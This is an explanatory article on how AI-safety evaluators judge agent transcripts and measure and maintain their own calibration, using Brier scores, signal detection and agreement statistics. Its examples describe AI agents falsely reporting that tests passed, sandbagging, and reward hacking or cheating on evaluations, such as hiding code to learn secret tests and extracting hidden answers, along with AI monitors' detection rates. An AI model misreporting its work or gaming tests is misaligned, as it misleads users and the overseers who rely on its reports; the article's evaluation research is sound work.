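# How evaluators of AI safety develop and keep calibrated judgment

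## What does a safety evaluator judge, and what is uncertain about it?

AI safety evaluation tests AI systems for behaviour that could cause harm or that breaks their makers' rules. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests and use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Software runs most of the tests and scores many of them, but at some point a person, the evaluator, reads what the system wrote or did and decides whether it shows a failure. A failure is behaviour that breaks the standard the evaluation applies, whether or not anyone notices it. The evidence is often incomplete, so evaluators are more certain of some decisions than others, even when nobody records how certain they are.

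### The people who judge

Red-teamers write prompts or hold whole conversations meant to provoke harmful output from a model, and report what worked. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 22 practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, write that the practice came out of military war-gaming and then computer security. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods. They found that participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and that engagements lasted anywhere from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some of the instructions did not define what counted as a harmful response.

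Annotators label outputs that someone else has collected, for example as harmful or not harmful, or with a grade from 0 to 5. Transcript reviewers read the records of agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code terminal or a web browser. A transcript contains the agent's messages, its commands, their results and sometimes its written reasoning. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts. Many of the transcripts the institute generates would fill dozens of pages.

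Domain experts grade answers that other evaluators lack the knowledge to judge. A physician can tell whether medical advice would hurt a patient who followed it, and a microbiologist can tell whether an answer would really help someone grow a pathogen. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide with contributors from several evaluation bodies, notes that specialised topics often need such experts. One person may do more than one of these jobs in the same week.

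### One transcript, three uncertainties

In an invented case, a company asks a coding agent to fix how its billing software handles leap years, and to run the test suite before finishing. The agent reads six files and edits two. Its last message is "Fixed. All 212 tests pass." The agent never ran the tests. The reviewer, who has only the transcript, searches it for a command that would run the tests and finds none. But the recording software failed to save eleven steps near the end.

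The reviewer's first doubt is about what happened. Cases like this also occur in real use. The research group Transluce looked for them in 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Its rubric treats "tests pass" as an unsupported claim if the record contains no test run. That inference holds only if the record is complete. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make it a principle that the software around the agent must record all significant parts of its activity. In the invented case, the tests could have run during the missing steps, and a fuller log would show whether they did. But even a complete log can't always settle what happened. METR, a non-profit research group that tests frontier models, says in *MALT* (2025), its collection of labelled transcripts, that some sandbagging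 (deliberate underperformance) probably leaves no trace in a transcript.

Suppose the log turns up and shows no test run. The evaluator still has to decide whether the message counts as a failure, and more of the log won't settle that. The test in Transluce's rubric is whether a reasonable user would come away with a false picture of the work. A caveat excuses the agent only if it names the specific gap, so "let me know if you hit issues" would not cover an unrun test suite. The evaluator judges severity separately, based on the consequences and how flagrant the conduct was. Some cases remain uncertain even with these criteria, so the rubric includes a "tough call" mark for those where repeated judgments would split about evenly. In one of its examples, an agent listed a navigation link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. But the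 agent had written the link itself, and the deployment had succeeded.

METR ran into the same difficulty in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring code or the task setup. In one task, the agents often assumed that the answers to a programming contest were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, but no answers were there. METR counted this as reward hacking but admitted that it was unclear whether it was "actually 'cheating'". Better rules reduce this kind of doubt. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that one of its security tests forbade agents to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although its own staff thought it reasonable to download the program's source code. Clearer rules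 led to fewer false alarms from its review system. Some doubt remains, since experts can disagree about the standard itself.

Finally, an evaluator may not know how often the behaviour would recur, and a single transcript provides almost no evidence about that. METR found that o3, an OpenAI model, reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs across one suite of tasks and in every run of one particular task from another suite. METR suggests the rates differed because the model could see the whole scoring function in the second suite. The rate therefore depends on the task and the instructions as well as the model. It may also depend on the user. In Transluce's data, one person's sessions supplied almost half of the severe cases of agents evading review, possibly because that person had written down explicit review rules that the agents could break.

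Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Transluce judged 1.8% of the sessions in its public dataset to contain a severe false report of success. A reviewer who reads 50 sessions drawn at random from a pool with that rate has about a 40% chance of seeing no such report (0.982^50).

Keeping the three apart helps when putting a number on a verdict. Suppose the reviewer is 90% sure that no test ran, and 80% sure that the message counts as a failure if none did. If the message could not be a failure for any other reason, the probability of a failure is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. From the 72% alone, a colleague could not tell whether to look for the missing log or ask for a clearer rule. The product does not include recurrence, which is a rate over many runs and can be estimated only with more runs.

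### Two things called calibration

An evaluator's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often failures occur, so that about 80% of the cases given an 80% chance of failure prove to be failures. Calibration is a property of many judgments together, so nobody can tell from one verdict whether the 72% above was well calibrated. Over a long series, statisticians can measure the gap between the stated probabilities and the actual failure rates.

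Prevalence is the share of reviewed cases that are failures, and it depends on how the cases reached the reviewer. METR searched for suspicious runs by keyword and by anomalous score, so it warns against reading the share of positive labels in its collection as the rate of bad behaviour. Outcome feedback means learning, after each judgment, what the right answer was. In the billing case, someone would have to recover the missing steps and tell the reviewer whether the tests had run. Drift is a change over time in an evaluator's standard or accuracy on the same kind of case. A reviewer who flagged every unrun test in March but by September no longer flags them when the code looks fine has drifted, perhaps without noticing.

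People who manage annotation work use "calibration" differently, to mean getting raters to agree. Several people label the same items, compare their answers, discuss the differences and adjust the rubric until their labels match. Dubois and colleagues use the word both ways in a single table, once for a metric that applies to graders with stated confidence, and once in the heading over remedies such as examining disagreements between raters. "Agreement training" would be a clearer name for the second use.

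Training raters to agree does not make their labels correct. Suppose three raters judge whether an agent misreported its work in twenty transcripts, but read only the closing messages. In ten, the agent truthfully writes that it could not run the tests. In the other ten, it writes that all tests passed, though it ran none. The truthful messages sound bad, so all three raters label them failures, and the confident ones sound fine, so all three pass them. Any agreement statistic will be perfect, yet all sixty labels are wrong. Because they read only the closing messages, the raters are in the same position as the user whom the agent misled. If they also wrote "95% sure" beside every label, their calibration in the probability sense would be as bad as it can be at that confidence level, since none of the labels is right.

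Agreement is still useful, because a team whose members apply different standards cannot report a meaningful single failure rate. But agreement shows only that people judge alike, so evidence from outside the group is needed to establish whether they are correct. In this example, that evidence was in the command log.

### A measurement that hung on judgment

Such judgments can matter to a published result, as in METR's (2026) report of 26 June 2026 on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR used the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length here means the time a human would need, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) distinguishes from how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks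 that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in the model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then computed the model's time horizon with the cheating runs counted in different ways.

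| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

These figures differ only in how they treat the runs that METR had already identified as cheating. Reading the transcripts more closely would not show which row is correct, because each measures something different. The first row estimates what the model can do within the rules. The interval in the middle row is very wide because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks.

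Evaluators have to recognise cheating before they can decide how to score it. Under the standard rule, a cheating run that nobody catches counts as a success and raises the horizon, while an honest run wrongly flagged as cheating lowers it. Under the most generous rule, the flags hardly matter because flagged and unflagged successes count the same. A team that recognised none of the cheating would therefore publish something near the top figure, even if it applied the standard rule in good faith. METR says the horizon depends on "our detection and treatment of cheating attempts", but the table varies only the treatment.

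METR gives no estimate of how many cheating runs it missed, but its post from the previous year shows that misses are likely. In that post, METR compared two methods of finding reward hacks in an older model's runs. One looked for abnormally high scores, and the other used an AI monitor. Both found the same two cases, the monitor found two more, and the score check found one that the monitor missed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its view that the model was not far beyond the state of the art was based on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend.

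### Why people still judge

The volume of transcripts is one reason to leave the whole job to software. CAISI says in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* that reading every transcript by hand would have been infeasible, and warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. AI reviewers now do much of the first reading. In the Transluce study, one model applied the rubric and another generated arguments against every verdict of "severe".

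People are still involved in grading partly because automatic graders make mistakes that someone has to find. Kirgis and colleagues examined a customer-service benchmark for agents and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. AI judges helped identify suspect tasks, and the researchers then checked each one by hand. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score across 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeded on every repeated attempt. Dubois and colleagues list some faults of AI judges, which include starting to do the task instead of grading it, reporting content that is not in the transcript, and favouring output from models like themselves.

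The volume of false alarms matters too. On METR's labelled transcripts, the best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones. Suppose a monitor with an 85% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate checks 10,000 sessions, of which 1.8% contain a severe failure. It finds 153 of the 180 failures and raises 491 false alarms. About three in four flags are wrong, so somebody has to sort them before anyone acts on them. This is only an illustration, because the 1.8% comes from different data than the monitor's rates.

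A grader's accuracy is unknown until someone compares its labels with those from another source. METR was already using AI monitors but had no ground truth to test them against, so it built its collection by having contractors and staff review 2,690 transcripts. Automated grading also still depends on human judgment, because people write the standard that the software applies. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks, keeping the attacking model the same and changing only the instructions. The wording predicted how often attacks succeeded, and explicit definitions of harm were associated with lower success rates.

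Whether this will last is open to dispute. In writing about how to combine human and AI raters, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that humans are by definition the source of information about human values, so some human input will always be necessary to confirm that a system respects them. A commenter replied that a sufficiently good AI could predict what a committee of humans would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. The researchers asked how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. Their reply seems right, but it defends human judgment only as a check on the AI, and they accept that a system that passed the check could need less human input.

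Even so, human verdicts are not always reliable. METR found cheating easy to recognise when the model described its own strategy. Otherwise it was hard, and reviewers had to know the task and read the code carefully. METR expects it may one day lose confidence in its manual review. If reviewers mislabel transcripts, a monitor tuned to match their labels will repeat their mistakes across the transcripts it reads.

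## How can one tell whether an evaluator is calibrated, and stays so?

To check an evaluator's judgment, a team needs cases with known answers, such as seeded items placed among the real cases. With enough of them, the team can measure whether the evaluator's probabilities match the failure rates, how well the evaluator tells failures from non-failures, and how much evidence the evaluator wants before flagging a case. Any of these can change over months of reviewing while the others stay the same.

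### Scoring the probabilities

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average, across transcripts, of the squared difference between the evaluator's probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 if the transcript was a failure and 0 if it was not. A perfect score is 0, and an evaluator who writes 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose an evaluator reads 100 transcripts and gives 20 of them a 0.9 probability of failure and the other 80 a probability of 0.1. Fourteen of the 20 and four of the 80 turn out to be failures. The squared error is 0.01 for each of the 90 transcripts on which the evaluator was close, and 0.81 for each of the ten on which the evaluator was far off. These errors add up to 9, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.09.

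That number alone doesn't show what the evaluator did well or badly. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error measures the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To compute it, one groups the transcripts by stated probability, squares the gap in each group, and averages the squares, weighting each group by its share of the transcripts. Here the evaluator said 0.9 for 20% of the transcripts, where the failure rate was 0.7, and 0.1 for the other 80%, where it was 0.05. The calibration error is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.05)², or 0.010. Forecasters call this "reliability", although a lower value is better.

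Resolution measures how far the evaluator's probabilities separate failures from the rest. It is the average squared difference between each group's failure rate and the overall rate of 18%, weighted by group size. Here that is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.18)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.18)², or 0.0676. Higher resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it.

Uncertainty is the overall failure rate times the overall non-failure rate, 0.18 × 0.82, or 0.1476. It depends only on the cases and is largest when half of them are failures.

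An evaluator who wrote 0.18 beside every transcript would be perfectly calibrated, because 18% of those cases are failures, but the scores wouldn't help anyone choose which transcripts to read first. The table compares that evaluator with the real one, and with a corrected version of the real one in which 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.1 becomes 0.05.

| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
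|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (as given) | 0.010 | 0.0676 | 0.1476 | 0.0900 |
| 0.7 and 0.05 (corrected) | 0 | 0.0676 | 0.1476 | 0.0800 |
| 0.18 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.1476 | 0.1476 |

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows how to calculate the components from the last column alone. Calibration error is the first score minus the second, and resolution is the third minus the second. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can repair calibration afterwards but cannot improve resolution. A team can read this evaluator's 0.9 as 0.7 without retraining anyone, but no such adjustment will separate the 14 failures in that group from the six false alarms.

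Brier scores from batches with different failure rates are not comparable. At the 1.8% rate of severe false reports in Transluce's data, someone who reads nothing and predicts 0.018 every time scores about 0.018, a fifth of the working evaluator's 0.09.

Evaluators with equal resolution are not always equally useful, as *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose 50 of 100 transcripts are failures. One evaluator identifies 20 certain failures and gives each of the rest a 37.5% chance of failure. Another identifies 20 that are certainly fine and gives each of the rest a 62.5% chance of failure. Both are calibrated, and both have a resolution of 0.0625. But the first is more useful to a team that needs proof before it accuses a model of cheating, and the second to a team deciding which transcripts it can safely skip.

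### Chance of failure and confidence in a verdict

All these probabilities are chances that a transcript contains a failure. On many review forms, reviewers instead give a verdict and say how sure they are of it. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, treats these as separate tasks. The chance of failure runs from 0 to 1, while confidence in a choice between two verdicts runs from 0.5 to 1, because anyone less than 0.5 sure should have picked the other verdict. An evaluator who gives a 0.1 chance of failure therefore has 0.9 confidence that the transcript is fine.

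The same judgments can look different on the two scales. In the example, the evaluator was 90% confident in all 100 verdicts and 90 of them were right, so calibration on the verdict scale is perfect. But only 70% of the flags were right, compared with 95% of the passes. The evaluator was overconfident in the flags and underconfident in the passes, and these errors cancel out in the average. A team that uses the verdict scale should at least score flags and passes separately.

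A calibration curve makes such errors visible. It plots the stated probability along the bottom and the observed failure rate up the side, so a perfectly calibrated evaluator's points lie on the diagonal. Both of this evaluator's points lie below it. To describe the shape of the error, Hegeman and colleagues fit a line after converting probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log-odds of observed rate = α × log-odds of stated probability + β

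If β is below zero, the evaluator overestimates the chance of failure across the range. If α is below 1, the evaluator states probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their ability to tell cases apart warrants, which is called over-extremity. For the 100 transcripts, α is 0.86 and β is −1.05, so the main fault is a general overestimation of the chance of failure.

The 300 novices in Hegeman and colleagues' own experiment had a different fault. They judged the probability that pictured white blood cells were of a type associated with cancer, and in the first phase their probabilities were too extreme, with α averaging about 0.28 and β close to zero. At that slope, cells given a 90% chance of being the cancer-associated type are that type only about 65% of the time.

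### Ability and standard

Often the records hold only verdicts, with no probabilities. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering, still allows a team to separate an evaluator's ability from the standard the evaluator applies. It needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of failures that the evaluator flags, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of non-failures that the evaluator flags. Then:

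d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The theory assumes that each transcript gives the evaluator some amount of evidence of failure, and that these amounts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for failures and one for non-failures. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks. The criterion, c, is how far the evaluator's threshold for flagging is above the midpoint between the peaks.

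Suppose an evaluator flags 80% of failures and 10% of non-failures in spring, then 60% and 3% in autumn. In spring, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12, and c is 0.22. In autumn, d′ is 2.13 and c is 0.81. The nearly unchanged d′ means the evaluator can still tell failures from non-failures as well as before, while the higher c means it now requires more evidence before flagging one.

Percent correct would be a misleading measure of this change. Among 1,000 transcripts with 100 failures, the spring evaluator catches 80 failures and raises 90 false alarms, so 89% of the verdicts are correct. The autumn evaluator catches 60 and raises 27, so 93% are correct. Accuracy has risen even though the number of missed failures has doubled from 20 to 40. Whether the stricter standard is a mistake depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, but the team should at least know that the standard has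 changed.

If the two bell curves differ in width, a shift in standard alone can change d′. An evaluator who catches every failure in a small batch gets an infinite d′, so analysts usually add half a case to the counts before calculating. Even with this correction, small samples give unreliable results. With 20 known failures in each season, the fall from 80% to 60% would mean 12 hits instead of 16, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

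### How many judgments a calibration curve needs

Estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments, according to Hegeman and colleagues. They collected 100 judgments per person before their intervention and used 120 afterwards, sorting them into five equal bins. People tend to give round numbers, and a probability of exactly 20% could go in either of two bins, so the researchers computed each measure with both placements and averaged the results.

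A hundred judgments is a low minimum, because the precision of the curve depends on how many fall in each bin. In the worked example, 14 failures out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 48% and 85%. If the evaluator's estimate of 0.9 had been accurate, 14 or fewer failures would have occurred only about 1% of the time, so the overconfidence in the flags is probably real. The evidence about the passes is weaker, because four or fewer failures out of 80 would have occurred about 9% of the time if the estimate of 0.1 had been accurate.

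Chance also inflates the calibration error, because squaring makes every random gap positive. A bin with a true failure rate of p adds p(1 − p)/N on average, where N is the total number of judgments. A perfectly calibrated evaluator who uses five levels (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) will show an average calibration error of 0.0085 after 100 judgments, almost as much as the 0.010 in the worked example. After 500 judgments the average falls to 0.0017. The novices who judged blood cells averaged about 0.065, which is far too large to be noise of this kind.

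The same sampling noise makes a correction look better than it is. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the decomposition computed from a sample gives an overly optimistic estimate of the score that recalibration could reach. If a team lowers its 0.9 forecasts to 0.7 because of one batch, the change partly fits noise in that batch, so the team should check it on another.

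### When overconfidence comes from the test

People tend to look more overconfident on hard sets of questions than on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Merkle proved that nearly every judge will show it on nearly every realistic test, including judges whose confidence is perfectly calibrated on each item and judges whose confidence is unrelated to the questions. For years, many psychologists had instead taken the effect as a fact about how people think.

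Researchers calculate overconfidence as mean confidence minus the proportion correct, and they also use the proportion correct to measure how hard the questions are. Chance variation in that proportion therefore affects both measures. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) gives an example with four sets of judgments. True accuracy and mean confidence are both 75% in every set, but by chance the observed accuracy is 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The judge then seems underconfident on the two "easy" sets and overconfident on the two "hard" ones, although nothing about the judge differs between them. The ends of the confidence scale have a similar effect. Someone who is certain can only err downwards when writing the number, so noise makes people look underconfident on the easiest items.

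Measured calibration also depends on how the tester chose the questions. Juslin and colleagues collected results from 130 groups of people who had answered two-option general knowledge questions. When researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the world's countries, mean confidence was 73% and accuracy was 72%. When the questions were not chosen at random, confidence was again 73% but accuracy was 64%. Some of this difference in overconfidence remained when they compared question sets of equal difficulty. At 65% accuracy, overconfidence was ten percentage points on the non-random questions and five on the random ones.

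This matters for evaluators because the transcripts they are tested on are rarely a random sample. If a team tests a reviewer on the most deceptive transcripts it can find, the reviewer will look overconfident, even if they are well calibrated on ordinary ones. It is more dangerous to make the opposite error and assume that a reviewer who is well calibrated on ordinary transcripts is also well calibrated on deceptive ones. Across 16 experiments, Koriat (2018) found that people were more confident when right than when wrong on items that most people got right, but that the relationship reversed on items that most people got wrong. An evaluator who does well on ordinary transcripts could therefore be most confident when wrong on transcripts that mislead most readers. A team should test evaluators on both ordinary and deceptive transcripts, and report the results separately.

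Regression to the mean can also produce apparent overconfidence. Suppose half the transcripts in a batch have a 30% chance of being failures and half have a 70% chance, and the evaluator senses this correctly but reports it with random error. For the 30% cases the evaluator writes 10%, 30% or 50%, equally often, and for the 70% cases 50%, 70% or 90%. Every case marked 90% then has a 70% chance of being a failure, and every case marked 10% has a 30% chance, so the calibration curve shows estimates that are too extreme. Yet the estimates for the 70% cases average 70%, and those for the 30% cases average 30%. Whether the evaluator looks biased therefore depends on whether one groups the cases by estimate or by true chance. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) uses this point to explain why two research traditions had reported opposite errors.

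Harvey (1997) disputed that this explains away overconfidence, objecting that those who call it a regression effect use "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain. Juslin and colleagues' review also covers only general knowledge questions, which are very different from agent transcripts. If judgments given as "90%" come true 70% of the time, a team that acts on them has a problem whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Averaging several independent judgments of the same transcript reduces random error but not a bias that all the judgments share.

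### Agreement when nearly everything passes

Teams without known answers often fall back on agreement between raters. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the cases. When nearly all cases share one label, chance agreement is close to 100%, so a few disagreements can bring kappa close to 0.

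Suppose two reviewers read 100 transcripts and agree on 96. If they both flag 48, both pass 48, and each flag a different two of the other four, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.92. Now suppose failures are rare. They both flag two, both pass 94, and again disagree on four in the same way. Each reviewer now flags only 4% of the transcripts, so chance agreement rises to 92.3% and kappa is only 0.48.

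In *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), three raters checked labels on records of simulated household tasks. They confirmed the proposed label in 98.1% of 470 verdicts, and raw agreement on shared records was between 90% and 100%. But Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was as low as 0.45 in one session. The researchers treated raw agreement as the main evidence and kappa as a conservative lower bound.

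That reading is reasonable for their data, but it would be risky in safety review. Their software had planted the faults and written the labels, so almost every label was right, and a rater who clicked "correct" without reading would have agreed with the others nearly as often as one who read. In the invented case with rare failures, kappa is low because the two reviewers flagged six transcripts between them but agreed on only two of those. If each had flagged two transcripts and they had agreed on none, raw agreement would still have been 96%, but kappa would have been slightly below zero. Publishing the four counts, or reporting agreement on flags and on passes separately, is more informative.

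### Has the evaluator changed, or have the cases?

An evaluator's scores can get worse because the work has become harder, even if the evaluator's judgment hasn't changed. Suppose a reviewer gets 95% of clear transcripts right and 70% of ambiguous ones, and always claims to be 90% sure. In March, 80 of 100 transcripts are clear, so 90 verdicts are right and the reviewer looks calibrated. By September the team is testing a subtler model, and only 40 of 100 transcripts are clear. With the same accuracy on each kind, the reviewer now gets 80 verdicts right and looks overconfident by ten percentage points.

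Comparing the two months separately for clear and ambiguous transcripts solves this, because the reviewer's accuracy on each kind is the same in both months. Somebody other than the reviewer has to decide which transcripts are ambiguous. In the blood cell study, three specialists rated how typical each image was, and those ratings set the difficulty levels. If a team instead called a transcript hard because the reviewer had got it wrong, it would build the hard–easy effect into the comparison.

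Calibration also depends on the failure rate. An evaluator that flags 80% of failures and 10% of sound transcripts is right about 89% of its flags when half the transcripts are failures, but only about 30% when 5% are. If it gives every flag 90% confidence, it will become badly overconfident when the failure rate drops from 50% to 5%, even if its sensitivity (d′) and decision threshold (c) stay the same.

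A more direct test is to include the same items in every round of evaluation. Hegeman and colleagues used the same 20 images in every phase of their experiment, ten of each cell type and balanced across difficulty levels. They drew the remaining images afresh each time, in fixed proportions of easy and hard. A review team could do the same with transcripts whose answers it knows. If results fall on new transcripts but hold steady on the common items, the cases have probably changed; if results fall on both, the evaluator's judgment has probably changed. Twenty items are too few to follow one person closely, since a single changed verdict moves the score by five points. Reviewers may also remember the items, so teams disguise the repeats. Old items also cannot test whether a reviewer recognises kinds of failure that emerged after the team chose them.

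An evaluator's scores can also be compared with those of colleagues who judge the same cases. In the blood cell experiment, accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points between the first and last phases in all three groups, whichever version of the AI's predictions they had seen in between. A researcher who had studied only one group might have credited the gain to the version that group saw. If every reviewer's score drops in the same month, harder cases are a likely explanation, though the whole team's standard may have shifted.

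A comparison group is especially important for judging whether retraining worked. A manager who retrains the three reviewers with the worst calibration in one month will usually see them improve the next month even if the training did nothing, because their poor scores were partly bad luck. Randomly choosing three of six poor scorers to retrain, then comparing them with the other three, would show how much of the improvement came from the training.

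## When does experience make an evaluator better?

With enough known answers, a team can tell from an evaluator's scores whether the evaluator has improved, but not why. Practice makes people better at some jobs, such as forecasting the weather, but in others it mostly makes them more confident. Since the 1990s, researchers who study expertise have largely agreed on what distinguishes the two kinds of job.

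### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong. Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuition worked, such as fire crew commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein compared their evidence. They had expected to disagree but found that they agreed on most questions.

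Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation calls up a memory, and the memory provides the answer. The fire commanders Klein studied usually considered only one course of action, because years of fires had taught them what to do in similar situations. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers identified the cues by asking them about particular cases. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature.

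This kind of recognition is reliable only under two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning that what a person can observe is stably related to what turns out to be true. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building very likely shows signs before it collapses, so a fire commander can learn them. Public information probably contains no sign of where a share price will go next, because traders would already have acted on it, so experience doesn't help. Valid cues can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but learn which bets are worth making.

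Feeling sure does not make up for the lack of either condition. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. He strongly felt that he got to know each candidate, and was convinced he could predict how well they would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Yet he remained just as convinced about each new candidate, which he called the illusion of validity.

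Confidence misleads partly because it depends much more on how well the evidence fits together than on how good it is. Repeated weak evidence makes people too sure, and agent transcripts can contain a lot of it. In the invented billing case, the agent might say in a code comment, a progress note and its last message that the tests pass. All three statements come from the agent, so the repetition gives the reviewer no more reason to believe the claim.

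Skill at one task also may not extend to a similar one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. Auditors who are good at judging accounts receivable, for example, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An evaluator who has learned to find bugs in an agent's code may likewise have no special ability to tell whether the agent was hiding them. Neither the evaluator nor the team can easily see where the skill ends.

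### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if it gives clear and immediate feedback. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) uses his contrasting term, "wicked", for environments where feedback is distorted, ambiguous or late. Kahneman and Klein use it for environments where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients and his predictions came true. An evaluation team could create a similar loop. If it tunes an AI monitor on a reviewer's labels and then checks the reviewer against the monitor, the monitor will repeat the reviewer's mistakes and so appear to confirm them.

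Hogarth and his colleagues later described inference as having two settings, one in which people acquire information and one in which they use it. They call an environment kind if the two settings match. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, the Amazon engineer Brooker (2019) found the idea useful for thinking about engineering problems. Someone who trains on bugs planted in short scripts and then reviews forty-page transcripts from a research agent is working in a different setting from the one they learned in, even if the feedback during training was good.

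Weather forecasting is the standard example of a kind environment. In many studies, people who say they are 90% confident are right only about 70% of the time. But when the meteorologists whom Murphy and Winkler studied in 1977 gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Other researchers have found that experienced bridge players and horse bettors are almost as well calibrated. Forecasters make the same sort of prediction every day from cues such as barometric pressure and wind, and they learn within 24 hours whether it rained. The definition of rain also stays the same. A safety evaluator practises as often as a forecaster does, but may never learn the right answer, and the definition of a failure may change with the next version of the rubric.

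Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that how well experts perform depends on the task. He noted that researchers had disagreed about experts partly because decision researchers had mostly studied people such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people such as physicists. His review found good performance among livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots and accountants, poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts, and both among nurses, physicians and auditors. The tasks that experts did well tended to be repetitive and predictable, to offer feedback, and to involve things that don't change. Experts did worse when they had to judge behaviour or disagreed about what they were looking at.

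Transcript review has some of the features Shanteau lists as favourable to expert judgment and some he lists as unfavourable. A transcript doesn't change while someone reads it, and a reviewer can split the judgment into parts. But the reviewer is judging behaviour, and experts often disagree about it. Shanteau's lists can't show which feature matters most, because the favourable ones tend to occur together.

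Long experience isn't enough, even in a kind environment. Anders Ericsson, who studied top performers in fields such as music and chess, found that they typically had about ten years or 10,000 hours of experience, but that people stop improving when the work no longer challenges them. To keep improving, they need deliberate practice, which means working consciously on a specific task that is unfamiliar but relevant to later challenges. For example, a reviewer might spend a week on transcripts in which agents misreport test results, instead of reading whatever comes in.

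Targeted exercises for evaluators are promising but unproven. Larrick and Feiler point out that researchers arrived at the 10,000-hour figure by finding experts and counting back through their hours of practice, so it describes gifted people who kept going. Some chess players became grandmasters after only 3,000 hours. A 2014 meta-analysis by Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variance in performance in games, but less than 1% in the professions. Part of the gap may be because practice is harder to define and record in a profession than in chess.

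### The failures a reviewer never hears about

In 1978, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth described a problem with learning from one's own decisions. Managers find out how the people they hired perform, but not how the people they rejected would have performed. So they can't tell whether the qualities they look for predict success. Transcript reviewers have a similar problem, because colleagues usually investigate only the transcripts the reviewers flag.

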